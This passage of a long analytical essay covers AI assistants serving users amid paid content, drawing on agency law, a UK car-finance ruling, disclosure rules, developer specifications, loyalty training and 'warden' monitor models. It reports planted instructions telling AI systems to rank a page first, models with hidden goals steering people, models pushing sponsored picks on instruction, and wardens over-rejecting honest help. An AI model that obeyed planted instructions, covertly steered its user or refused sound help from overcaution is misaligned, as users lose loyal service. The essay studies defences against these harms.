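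The separation between the conversations could also fail in the other direction if ChatGPT saved the newspaper agent's claims to memory and used them in the next day's briefing. The label would then no longer protect the resident. Even a labelled agent can be very persuasive. More than half of the readers who saw labels chose a sponsored book, although their adviser was also supposed to be helping them search. A user who knows that an agent works only for a newspaper may be more careful, but Salvi and colleagues didn't test that.

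### What an agent owes its principal

People have long relied on human agents to buy property, sell goods and manage money, and third parties have long tried to pay those agents on the side. The American Law Institute summarises how US courts deal with this in its Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006. Courts often follow the Restatement, though it isn't a statute.

Section 8.01 requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. Section 8.02 forbids the agent from taking a material benefit from a third party in connection with that work. A human assistant who accepted a dollar from the newspaper for choosing its investigation would break this rule even if the investigation was the best choice. The principal can generally claim the payment without proving a loss. That would help the resident, who would struggle to prove that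 one dull article cost them 60 cents.

Section 8.03 forbids an agent to deal with the principal on behalf of the other side, which could matter if one company ran both the resident's assistant and the newspaper's bargaining agent. Section 8.05 forbids an agent to use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes, so selling the resident's $12 limit to the newspaper would be a clear breach. Section 8.04, on competing with the principal, will rarely affect a reader.

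Under section 8.06, the principal can consent to any of this if the agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. Consent can cover a specified type of transaction, so the resident wouldn't have to approve every article. But stating in the terms of service that the operator "may receive payments from partners" would probably not be enough, because the resident still wouldn't know whether payments change the ranking.

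Informed consent therefore requires more than the "sponsored" label familiar from advertising rules. In the book experiment, people who had seen labels were as likely as those who hadn't to give up their book after the researchers revealed the manipulation. Either the labels had left out something these readers cared about, and so hadn't given them enough information to consent, or the researchers' account of the manipulation put them off.

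The Restatement treats a computer program as a tool, not as an agent in the legal sense, so these duties fall on people and companies. The resident would have to show that the operator itself had taken on a duty of loyalty.

### Why the car dealers owed no loyalty

Hopcraft, Wrench and Johnson, the customers in a British case, each bought a second-hand car from a dealer that also arranged the loan. The lenders paid the dealers commissions that the customers knew little or nothing about. Trethowans' *Fiduciary Duties in Motor Finance* (2025) explains that these undisclosed commissions would be bribes or secret profits if the dealers owed their customers a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty of undivided loyalty.

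The Court of Appeal sided with the customers in 2024, but on 1 August 2025 the UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the bribery and fiduciary claims ([2025] UKSC 33). According to Shoosmiths' *Supreme Court resets rules on motor finance*, the court held that a dealer arranging car finance has neither a fiduciary duty nor a lesser "disinterested" duty to give impartial advice.

The court reasoned that someone becomes a fiduciary by agreeing, in words or by conduct, to put another person's interests ahead of their own, and the dealers had not agreed to this. Each was selling a car for profit, as the customer could see, and the loan was part of the sale. Finding a loan for a customer doesn't imply that the dealer has given up its own interest in the deal. The customers' trust in the dealers and lack of financial experience didn't change this, because trusting someone doesn't commit them to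 putting your interests first.

The bribery claims failed for the same reason. In English law, a payment to someone's adviser counts as a bribe only if the adviser owes that person a fiduciary duty, and the dealers the lenders paid owed none.

Johnson still won, on a different ground. Section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 lets a court intervene when the relationship between a lender and a borrower is unfair. The lender, FirstRand, had paid the dealer a commission of £1,650.95, and the dealer had told Johnson about neither the payment nor its commercial tie to FirstRand, according to Cooley's *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Commissions*. The commission was 55 per cent of the total charge for the loan, which implies a charge of about £3,000. The dealer had to offer FirstRand the loan first, but the paperwork suggested that the dealer would choose from a panel of lenders. The court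 found the relationship unfair and ordered FirstRand to pay Johnson the amount of the commission, with interest.

Johnson had signed a document mentioning that the dealer might receive a commission. The court gave that statement little weight because it wasn't prominent and the lender couldn't assume an inexperienced customer had read and understood it. Two days after the judgment, Britain's financial regulator announced that it would consult on a compensation scheme for other borrowers, according to CMS's *Secret commissions*.

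### An assistant sold as working for the user

The operator of a personal assistant could argue that it is in the dealers' position because it is a business with its own interests, its users know that, and its terms of service may say that it isn't their agent. This argument is convincing for some products. A chatbot in an online bookshop is like the dealer because it is helping the shop sell books, and any sensible customer can see that.

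The argument is weaker for a general assistant such as Muse. The dealer had a car to sell, but an assistant that picks articles or negotiates a subscription may have nothing to sell except its help in choosing. It can also have more power than the dealers had. If the resident lets it subscribe to a newspaper without further approval, it can commit the resident to a contract, as agents in the legal sense commonly do. A monthly fee would support the resident's case, but an unpaid agent can owe loyalty too.

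Much would depend on what the operator had said about its product. After the ruling, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) advised brokers in other industries to check whether any part of their sales process implies a commitment that could make them fiduciaries. Operators should check their marketing for the same thing. "Works only for you" comes close to promising undivided loyalty. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* tells users that "answers are optimized based on what's most helpful to you". A court might read that as a promise or as a general description of the product. If an operator made statements like these while secretly taking money for recommendations, the user would have a much better claim than the car buyers did.

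If the operator has made no such promise, the factors that helped Johnson still describe an unfair deal well. Suppose the resident's assistant says it has compared several newspapers and recommends a $180-a-year subscription. The newspaper has paid the operator $99 for the sale, also 55 per cent, and its contract gives it first refusal on every local reader. Each of these facts has a counterpart in Johnson's case. Section 140A covers only credit agreements, so the resident would need a similar rule in general consumer law.

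Payments for single articles would be harder to challenge as unfair. The size of the commission counted heavily for Johnson, and a payment of a few cents looks trivial even if the operator collects it every morning across millions of users. A duty of loyalty would cover such payments because it forbids secret profits of any size. It is therefore the better rule for personal assistants, with an exception for payments to which the user has given informed consent.

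### The case for sponsorship

Operators reply that somebody has to pay for free assistants. OpenAI says on its page about testing advertisements that the ads help fund the free version of ChatGPT and Go, a low-cost subscription. Users who don't want advertisements can buy a more expensive plan, or keep the free version with fewer messages a day. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* says that without advertising, the premium subscriptions alone have to fund the free service.

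ChatGPT's advertising reached an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). AdExchanger reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so that is about $1.10 per user a year. But OpenAI is aiming for $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), which would require about $110 per user if the number of users stayed the same. Labelled advertisements may bring in that much, but a higher target makes it more tempting to sell influence over the answers too.

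The reply is a good defence of labelled advertisements beside an independent answer, and it could in principle also justify paid recommendations. Suppose sponsorship makes a $20-a-month assistant free, which saves the resident $240 a year, and each sponsored pick costs the resident 60 cents, as in the worked example. The resident saves money overall if the assistant makes fewer than 400 such picks a year. The resident gains $21 a year at one pick a day and loses $198 at two. An informed resident might reasonably accept the first arrangement and reject the second, but a resident who doesn't know about the payments can't tell them apart.

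Even at one pick a day, the resident could do better. At a dollar a pick, the newspapers would pay the operator $365 a year. If they gave that money to the resident as discounts instead, and the resident paid $240 for the assistant, the resident would be another $125 better off. The operator would get $125 less, which may be why it prefers sponsorship. But many people won't pay $240 in advance, and their only alternative to a sponsored assistant may be no assistant.

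Researchers can test whether advertising affects an assistant's answers. An operator could randomly give some free users a version without advertisements but with the same model and message limits, then ask judges to compare the answers without knowing which version produced them. Outside researchers could use the gradual launch of advertisements in ChatGPT, which had reached the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises more countries this year. Researchers could ask the same questions in countries with and without advertisements, before and after a launch, and check whether ChatGPT starts to recommend advertisers more often. They would have to allow for advertisers' other marketing, which can change the web pages that ChatGPT reads.

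To show that users benefit, the operator would have to publish how much of the sponsorship money goes into higher message limits or better free models, and how many users would leave if it charged them instead. The number of users who give up free messages to avoid advertisements is a start, but it measures how much people dislike seeing advertisements, not whether they would accept advice that someone else paid for.

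For paid recommendations, an operator could show users which articles their briefing would have included without sponsorship, then offer them the sponsored version free or the independent one at cost. The book experiment hints at how users might respond. After the reveal, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The rest stuck with their choice, but they gave up only a dollar, and nobody showed them the book they would have picked on their own.

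## What developers tell and train assistants to do

Many operators build their assistants on a model that another company trained, so the assistant comes with that company's rules. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI trains its GPT models to follow its Model Spec. Both documents cover whose instructions a model should obey, which matters when a newspaper's agent tries to give a user's assistant orders. The models don't always behave as their developers intend. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic makes a similar admission about Claude.

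### Whose orders count

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith use "principal" more broadly than economists do. Claude's principals are Anthropic, the operator and the user, the parties it takes instructions from and acts for. Everyone and everything else in a conversation is a non-principal, including other people, other companies' agents, web pages, search results and documents. In one of their examples, Claude negotiates for one person with an AI agent that represents another. This is the resident's situation when the newspaper's agent calls.

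A non-principal's instructions have no authority, and Claude should treat them as information. If the newspaper's page contains a line ordering AI systems to rank it first, Claude learns that the newspaper tries to rig rankings and has reason to trust it less. Claude should also treat whatever it gets back as information when it hands part of a job to other copies of itself. If a copy has read a publisher's pitch, its report may still repeat the publisher's claims, but any orders it repeats have no authority over Claude.

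OpenAI gets much the same result by ranking instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" that gives each instruction from OpenAI, developers and users a level of authority to settle conflicts between them. The first version of the Model Spec, from 2024, ranked tools last. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, that version also required models to treat instructions in quoted text, attached files and tool results as information.

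The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, also from OpenAI, presents it as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. But the list of risks, which previously included only misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions, now also includes manipulation by third parties.

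These rules work only if the model knows who wrote the text. They don't stop instructions from the "Summarize with AI" buttons described earlier, which arrive with the user's authority. Askell and Carlsmith do ask Claude to be wary of text in a user's message that is presented as coming from Anthropic or the operator, but that doesn't help here because the button's text isn't presented that way.

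### Honesty towards the other side, and advertisers

Askell and Carlsmith also say that Claude should be courteous to agents it doesn't obey if they are courteous in return, and that it can be suspicious of them once they are clearly adversarial. They say that in a negotiation it should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests.

If the newspaper's agent asks for the most the resident would pay, Claude could decline to answer, but it shouldn't claim that the limit is $8 when it is $12. Honesty puts the resident at a disadvantage against an agent willing to bluff. It can also help, because a newspaper that knows Claude doesn't lie has reason to believe Claude when it reports a rival's offer of $7.

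An advertiser isn't one of Claude's principals, so its wishes don't count as instructions. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, since replaced, set the goal of models "aligned with the needs of users and developers". A newspaper is neither a user nor a developer unless it builds its own product on GPT.

Advertisers can still reach the model through the operator. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to follow an operator's unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason, and to give the operator less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. An instruction to feature a sponsor's articles has an obvious business reason, and a loss of 60 cents is a small harm, so Claude might well follow it. Denying the sponsorship when the resident asks about it would be harder to reconcile with the constitution's high standards of honesty. But in the book experiment,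 all five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, pushed the sponsored books when told to, so the written rules didn't prevent paid persuasion there.

### How far to discount an advocate

Both companies' rules deal with commands, but a good pitch consists mostly of claims, such as "Our reporters obtained the utility's new price table." Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to use good judgement about such content, and suggest that it might trust a well-established programming tool but be sceptical of an unreliable website.

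This advice concerns how reliable a source is, not how partisan it is. The newspaper's agent might state only true facts, sincerely argue that the investigation is worth reading, and leave out everything that counts against reading it. Neither document specifies how much to discount such an argument. The worked example uses a likelihood ratio to set the discount, but an operator would have to supply the numbers.

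The new Model Spec contains guidance that applies to pitches that would change what the user wants. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells GPT to raise considerations the user may have overlooked, but not to treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. So if the newspaper's agent convinces the assistant that the resident ought to care more about local spending, the assistant should put that argument to the resident instead of quietly changing the briefing. Consulting the resident is practical for an occasional change of priorities, but not for each of forty articles every morning.

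Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules. Mowshowitz contrasts this with OpenAI's more rule-based approach and thinks the two have moved further apart. But Askell and Carlsmith accept that firm rules are better in some cases, such as when a lack of commitments would "create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Publishers' pitches look like such a case, because the resident did better when the assistant committed to a higher bar in the example of the newspaper's test readers.

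### Teaching a model to be loyal

Besides writing rules, developers can train a model to protect its user from another party, as Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did with small models in *Loyal Agents*. They argue that the usual goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness don't cover this, since an answer can be honest and helpful to a seller and still cost the buyer money. In their tests, GPT-5.5 revealed a renter's budget during a negotiation. It also changed its investment advice in response to invented endorsements and false urgency, although it had information about the client's need for ready cash.

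Loyalty here is a trained skill, separate from the legal duty discussed earlier. A loyal assistant withholds information the other side could exploit and keeps manipulative content from distorting its decisions. The first three families of cases in the table test secrecy, and the other three test resistance to manipulation.

| Family | Typical tasks | What the agent has to avoid | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
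| Bargaining | Renting a flat, buying a car | Revealing a price limit or a deadline | 2,500 |
| Redress | Complaints, insurance claims | Revealing gaps in the evidence or money problems | 1,500 |
| Gatekeeping | Job and visa applications | Revealing private facts about health or family | 2,700 |
| Financial advice | Choosing funds or insurance | Trusting fake experts and promised returns | 1,751 |
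| Commerce guidance | Shopping, travel, restaurants | Trusting fake reviews and sponsored rankings | 1,252 |
| Information guidance | News, politics, health | Trusting selective facts and invented quotations | 595 |

The last family includes 197 cases about reading news. The agent has to judge a claim when some of the material it reads omits context, plays on emotions or pushes an agenda. These cases are closer to a publisher's pitch than most of the shopping experiments are, though the agent judges a claim rather than picking articles.

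To build a manipulation case, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write the user's requirements and three possible decisions, followed by two to five pieces of sound evidence. The model then added two to five manipulative pieces, each arguing for a wrong decision. Two models independently worked out the right decision from the sound evidence alone, and the researchers kept the case only if both models agreed. They then shuffled all the evidence and removed the labels identifying its sources.

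In a case of this kind, the question might be whether a town's water is safe to drink. The sound evidence could be a laboratory report and the utility's notice, and the manipulative evidence could be an invented quotation from a doctor. Removing the labels makes the test harder than real use in one respect, because an assistant normally knows which messages came from the newspaper's agent.

### What earns a reward

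The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to the same case. A scoring system gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If four answers get rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the model becomes more likely to answer like the last and less likely to answer like the first.

In the secrecy cases, the reward is

reward = usefulness − 0.5 × leakage

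Another model plays the other side and tries to infer the user's private facts from the conversation alone. A judge then scores how much it recovered, with each fact weighted from 1 to 3 by how damaging it is.

Suppose the resident's $12 limit has a weight of 3, and the fact that the resident has no other local newspaper has a weight of 2. An answer that makes good progress towards a deal has a usefulness of 0.67. If it reveals the limit but not the other fact, leakage is 3/5 and the reward is 0.37. An equally useful answer that reveals neither fact has a reward of 0.67.

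When the researchers left out the guessing step and compared answers directly with the list of private facts, the trained model leaked 22.6 percentage points more. An answer can reveal a limit without stating it, as the headphone-shopping experiment also showed.

For the manipulation cases, the reward is

reward = −1 + 1.5 × correct + 0.5 × supported

where "correct" is 1 for the right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and "supported" is the degree to which sound evidence backs the agent's stated reasons. A right decision with fully supported reasons earns 1, a right decision with unsupported reasons earns 0.5, and a wrong decision earns between −1 and −0.5. The manipulative texts are fixed in advance, so the model doesn't practise against a persuader that changes its approach when the first one fails.

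### Before and after training

The table gives results on the test cases as percentages, with an arrow between the figures before and after training. The researchers did not give GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 loyalty training.

| Model | Private information leaked | Right decisions | Reasons supported by sound evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58 → 19 | 54 → 66 | 62 → 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 → 6 | 59 → 71 | 71 → 99 |
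| Marin 8B | 57 → 13 | 52 → 80 | 46 → 95 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 84 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 88 | 86 |

After training, the small models kept secrets about as well as the two commercial ones but still made more wrong decisions. Even Claude Opus 4.8 decided wrongly in about one case in eight. Some of these errors may have little to do with gullibility. Huang and colleagues examined the trained models' failures and found that the main problem was bad reasoning from genuine evidence.

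The last column makes the training look slightly more effective than it was. Trained models gave fewer reasons, and 15 to 23 per cent of their answers gave just one, so they had fewer chances to include an unsupported reason. When the researchers looked only at correct decisions, they still found that training improved the choice of evidence.

Prompting a model to reason about loyalty before answering is much cheaper than training, but the results varied widely between models. It raised Qwen3-4B's share of right decisions to 73 per cent, more than training did. Marin improved by less than 3 points, and both commercial models got slightly worse.

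A model could also learn to protect secrets by lying. The researchers checked for this in 500 answers from each model before and after training. At most 3.1 per cent contained false or misleading statements, and training made little difference. That fits Anthropic's position that an agent can be honest with the other side in a negotiation without working for it.

### Unfamiliar opponents and cases

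The test cases covered the same 42 kinds of situation and the same kinds of manipulation as the training cases, so good results don't show how a trained agent would handle a new kind of trick. News reading had only 20 test cases, so a single answer would change the score by 5 percentage points.

The researchers also tested Qwen and Llama against Claude Haiku 4.5, an opponent neither had faced in training, and the models kept 86.5 and 82.5 per cent of their reductions in leakage, respectively. They also ran the trained Qwen on PrincipalBench, a separate set of loyalty tests by Li and Shi. Its rate of harmful failures fell from 41.7 to 12.0 per cent, but its leakage rate fell only from 12.0 to 10.2 per cent. Leakage fell much more on the researchers' own cases, although there was also more of it to remove.

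Making a model more capable in general doesn't seem to be a substitute for loyalty training. Training Qwen on school mathematics improved its mathematics but made it worse at both parts of loyalty. Loyalty training did not lower its scores in mathematics or story comprehension.

### Does a loyal agent still listen?

An agent could pass many loyalty tests by distrusting everyone and saying very little. Huang and colleagues saw something like this when they trained Qwen to write stories. Its secrecy score improved, but its answers became less useful. Loyalty training, by contrast, raised usefulness in the secrecy cases in all three models, for example from 51 to 62 per cent in Marin. The loyalty-trained models also made more right decisions, which they could do reliably only by using the sound evidence.

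But the manipulative evidence in these cases was designed to contain nothing of value, so an agent could learn to reject anything that sounds like a pitch without losing points. The data include nothing like the newspaper's price table, which is true and useful even though it comes from an interested party. The experiment therefore can't show whether training made the agents ignore that kind of evidence.

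The definition of loyalty also requires an agent to base its decision on evidence the user has authorised, whether or not other claims are true. Taken literally, this would require the assistant to ignore the price table unless the resident had agreed to accept documents from publishers. In the worked example, that would leave the resident about 0.88 worse off per choice.

An operator could get round this by asking users to authorise a type of evidence, such as original documents that the assistant can open and check, while still excluding praise. To test whether an agent can tell such evidence from praise, researchers could give the opposing side one true and decisive fact in half of the cases and count how often the agent uses it.

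### A second model that only gives advice

An operator that can't retrain its model could add a second one, which Wachowiak and colleagues call a warden, to watch for manipulation. The warden reads the conversation and, after each message from the persuader, either sends the first model a private note or stays silent. It can't block messages or see the persuader's private reasoning, and the first model makes the final decision. The warden's instructions are to step in when it sees clear manipulation, suspicious claims or growing pressure, and to leave routine requests alone.

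The researchers tried this with 120 people, who each made four decisions while talking to Gemini 3 Flash: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which business plan to choose and which files a coding assistant could open. The model helped honestly in two of the conversations and had a hidden goal in the other two, such as steering the person into a fund that paid the broker a high fee.

Without a warden, the model with the hidden goal achieved that goal 65.4 per cent of the time. With the older Gemini 2.5 Flash as warden, the rate was 30.4 per cent. The reduction was largest for the investment, at 45 percentage points. It was smallest for hiring, at 19 points, and the hiring reduction wasn't statistically significant.

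In the simulated conversations described near the start, where models were the targets, wardens reduced the persuaders' success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 per cent. Wardens no more capable than the target reduced it to 13.5 per cent, nearly as well as wardens that matched the persuader, which reduced it to 10.8 per cent. Perhaps a weak model detects pressure more easily when it is only monitoring the conversation. An operator could therefore use a small, cheap warden such as Gemma 3 4B, an open model that was one of the two with the best balance between stopping manipulation and allowing honest help.

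Persuaders succeeded 23 points less often when wardens could explain what was wrong and what to do about it than when wardens could send only a standard risk warning. The researchers also tested the target with no warden, instructing it instead to watch for urgency, flattery and claims it couldn't verify. This worked fairly well, though several wardens did better. The instruction also included the advice to delay a decision rather than grant something doubtful, which would be a poor rule for an assistant choosing something for the resident to read at lunch.

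### What the warden costs

Wardens also made people and models reject honest help. The honest helper's success rate fell by 8.6 points with people and by 14.8 points with models. In the hiring conversations, the warden often mistook a discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment conversations, it treated an honest interest in the highest expected return as possible manipulation.

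Some of these rejections did little harm. People who refused to let the coding assistant read a whole folder usually offered to upload the files it needed. With the business plans, the warden moved people towards the better choice when the helper was honest.

Running a warden also takes an extra model call for each message, which adds up if forty publishers' agents write to the same assistant. The warden sees the user's private conversations too, so Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running it on the user's own device. Because the warden reads everything the publisher's agent writes, a prompt injection could target it as well as the assistant.

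### Being fooled and being closed to good reasons

An assistant can err by accepting a bad reason or rejecting a good one, and protecting against the first error can make the second more common. The table shows what the studies of wardens and loyalty training measured.

| Test | Accepting bad reasons | Rejecting good ones |
|---|---|---|
| People, without and with a warden | Persuader succeeded in 65.4% → 30.4% | Honest helper succeeded 8.6 points less often |
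| Models, without and with a warden | Persuader succeeded in 34.7% → 12.3% | Honest helper succeeded 14.8 points less often |
| Marin 8B, before and after loyalty training | Wrong decisions in 48% → 20%, including ordinary errors | Not tested with useful evidence from the opposing side |

Whether a warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is and how much each error costs. If q is the share of conversations in which the other side is manipulative, a warden helps a model when

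q × 22.3 × cost of being fooled > (1 − q) × 14.8 × cost of rejecting good help

If both errors are equally bad, q has to be above 40 per cent. With the figures for people, it has to be above 20 per cent.

In the worked example, the resident loses 0.6 if the assistant falls for empty praise and 1.5 if it ignores the price table, because the investigation would then have been worth 3.0 and the column is worth 1.5. With those losses, the warden helps an assistant only if more than 62 per cent of pitches are manipulative. An operator might therefore use a warden for subscription purchases but not for the morning briefing. The threshold would be higher for a recent model that is harder to fool than the weak targets in the simulations, unless it also ignored more of the warden's false alarms.

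These experiments probably underestimate the harm false alarms would do in publishing. The honest helper had no stake in the decision, whereas a newspaper's agent always tries to get its own article chosen. When it argues hard for a good investigation, it behaves much like the persuaders the warden is supposed to catch, so the warden would probably object to it more often than it did to the neutral helper.

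Other researchers have measured both errors. In the experiment described earlier, Robinson and colleagues' program guarded against bad advice and kept most of the benefit of good advice. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tan and others, which found that training can make models both more resistant to misleading pressure and more receptive to valid corrections. They also cite Li and Shi's work on the balance between leaking information and refusing too much. The market experiment with false awards measured only how often assistants were fooled.

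Robinson and Tan's results suggest that an assistant can accept fewer false claims without rejecting more true ones if it opens the price table, because the table shows whether a claim is true. Making the assistant more suspicious of everything leads it to reject more of both.

In a good test for publishing, the same partisan agent would argue equally hard for good and bad articles, and researchers would count how often the assistant picked each kind with and without the pitch. An assistant that weighs pitches well should pick more good articles after hearing from the agent, but no more bad ones.

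## What disclosure law requires when the reader is a machine

An assistant has to identify a claim as paid before it can discount it, and it has to tell the user about the payment so the user can judge the answer. Disclosure law has long required sellers to tell people about such payments, but legislators wrote most of it for people looking at a page. TIME's advertisements aimed at AI agents reach people only after a machine has read and rewritten them.

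Suppose an assistant tells a user that certified project managers earn 16 per cent more and links to TIME, but leaves out the label showing that the claim came from an advertisement by the Project Management Institute. The user now thinks TIME's reporters established the figure.

### American law and the net impression

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) applies this standard to advertisements that look like news, reviews or search results. Such an advertisement can be deceptive even if every claim in it is true, because people give more weight to a claim they believe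 is independent of the advertiser.

The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, which is what a reasonable consumer takes away from the whole ad, including its format. A disclosure isn't enough if people are still misled. By this test, the label that TIME shows the crawler doesn't help the user, who sees only an answer that seems to be based on TIME's reporting.

It is less clear whom the FTC could hold responsible. The FTC brought a case against the department store Lord & Taylor, which had paid for and approved an article in the fashion magazine Nylon that didn't disclose the payment. The store settled in 2016. The FTC's *Native Advertising: A Guide for Businesses* (2015) also tells advertisers to keep disclosures in place when others republish their advertisements, including in unpaid search results. An AI answer resembles a search result. The Project Management Institute could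 follow this advice by naming itself in every sentence that makes a claim, so that the source would remain after a search system cut the page into passages.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how the agency applies the same law to recommendations. An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. If the endorser has a tie to the seller that people wouldn't expect and that would affect how much they trust the endorsement, someone has to disclose it in a way that is hard to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. A note that only crawlers receive doesn't meet that standard.

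But the Guides are hard to apply here. TIME has a tie to the institute, but it attributed the claim to the institute instead of endorsing it. The assistant has no tie to disclose, and although it didn't endorse the claim either, it appears to the user to have done so.

American law is much clearer when the operator takes the money. In 2020, the comparison website LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC charges that it had sold places in its rankings of financial products while calling the rankings objective. In 2013, the FTC had also told search companies to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones, and to do so aloud if they gave results by voice. An operator that secretly sold places in its assistant's list of the best newspapers would have a weak defence.

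### European law and hidden payment

The EU's main rules are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Its first annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator needn't show that they changed anyone's decision. Point 11 covers editorial content that a trader has paid for to promote a product, unless the content makes the payment clear to the consumer. In a 2021 case between two companies called Peek & Cloppenburg, the EU's Court of Justice held that payment needn't be money, and that photographs supplied free for a magazine feature could count.

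Point 11 could apply to the answer about project managers in two ways. On one reading, TIME complied because its page identified the advertisement. On the other, the label had to be clear to the consumer, and no consumer saw it. The second reading fits the purpose of the rule better. But TIME's page didn't present the claim as editorial content, and the claim looked like journalism only in the assistant's answer.

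The directive may also not apply to a publisher at all. In *RLvS* (2013), a German newspaper had run sponsored articles without the word "advertisement", which local press law required. The Court of Justice held that the directive could not be used against the publisher in that situation, which left the matter to national law.

Point 11a, which the EU added in 2019, prohibits search results that don't clearly disclose advertisements or payments for a higher ranking. It would fit an assistant whose operator took a newspaper's money to recommend a subscription. It fits TIME's advertisements less well, because the rule is aimed at payments that reach the search provider directly or indirectly, and the Project Management Institute paid TIME. It is also awkward to apply to a morning briefing, since the user hasn't typed a query that morning.

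The more general ban on misleading omissions probably fits best. A trader can break it by failing to make the commercial intent of a practice clear, if that is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The institute paid for the text to influence answers, so a regulator could argue that everything from its brief to the answer on the user's screen is one commercial practice.

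Britain has its own version of these rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. CMS's *AI shopping agents* argues that the Act defines a commercial practice broadly enough to cover how AI companies design and operate their agents. According to Linklaters' *Custobots and consumer law*, the starting position of the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces the Act, is that consumer law applies even if a person delegates the decision to a bot.

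### Who has misled whom?

Only the user has been misled. The crawler received a clear label, and each of the three companies can blame something another company did.

| Party | What it did | Case against it | Its best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Wrote the claim and paid to get it into AI answers | It gains from a false impression that the claim is independent | It approved a labelled advertisement, and another company dropped the label |
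| Publisher | Sold the space and sent the page only to crawlers | Its name makes the claim more credible, and users can't easily see the label | It told the only reader it had |
| AI company | Repeated the claim without the label | It gave the user a misleading account of the source | The advertiser paid it nothing |

The publisher and the advertiser could go further and argue that telling the assistant is the same as telling the user. The law often treats what a human agent knows as known to the principal. An American case gives this argument some superficial support. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out a preliminary injunction Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the court held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems.

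But that case was about computer fraud, and it doesn't establish that a user knows everything their software has read. The Restatement treats a program as a tool, so a seller who shows the small print only to a customer's program hasn't shown it to the customer. The FTC's test depends on what a consumer would believe.

The case against the advertiser is the strongest of the three, because it wrote the claim, paid to distribute it and benefits when people mistake its origin. But the AI company can fix the problem most easily, since one change to how it stores passages would keep the labels on every publisher's advertisements. If a company knows that its system removes labels and doesn't fix the system, the excuse that nobody paid the company becomes weaker. This would all hold even if the 16 per cent figure were accurate, because the user would still be wrong about where it came from.

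### Rules designed for human attention

Busch (2026) argues in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* that the difficulty goes beyond a few unclear cases, because EU consumer law assumes that a human makes the decision to buy. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Members that gave the series support or input include Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have a stake in these rules.

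EU law requires online shoppers to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges them to pay, and nobody has settled whether an agent can do that for them. Other rules assume that someone is looking at a screen. When two programs deal with each other directly, there may be no screen to show a notice on, so Busch considers compliance "structurally impossible" in some cases.

Disclosure rules also reflect how little people can read. Long notices can leave a shopper worse informed (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026), so lawmakers have to choose between a complete notice and one that people will use. An agent can read a much longer notice. For each claim in a pitch, a newspaper could state who wrote it, who paid, how much, and how many reviews it left out. A person wouldn't read all that, but the assistant could use the number of omitted reviews to judge how much weight to give a handpicked five-star review.

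Agents have their own limits, though Busch is right that they don't share human limits of attention. In the market experiment with restaurants, several assistants chose much worse when they had 100 search results than when they had three. A thorough disclosure for each of forty articles might hide the payment among details that don't matter. A short form with fixed fields would be safer than a longer version of the notices people already ignore.

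European regulators judge a message by how the "average consumer", a reasonably observant person, would respond to it. Such a person may see that "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" mean the same thing, but GPT-4o strongly preferred headphones described the first way. A regulator applying this standard might find nothing wrong with a seller who chose that wording to exploit GPT-4o.

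EU law protects people from dark patterns (interface designs that trick or pressure users), but Busch finds no equivalent protection for the AI agents acting for them. One way to close this gap would be to judge a pitch by its effect on the user, whether it reaches them directly or through their agent. If wording leads a shopper's agent to overpay, the shopper loses as much money as if it had misled them directly.

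Busch wants firms to build information duties into the technical protocols that agents use to trade, which Busch calls "compliance by protocol". A protocol could reject any offer that left the "paid for by" field empty. This would stop a newspaper from forgetting to fill in the field, but not from lying in it, so somebody would still have to check a sample of offers.

### What Article 26 would add

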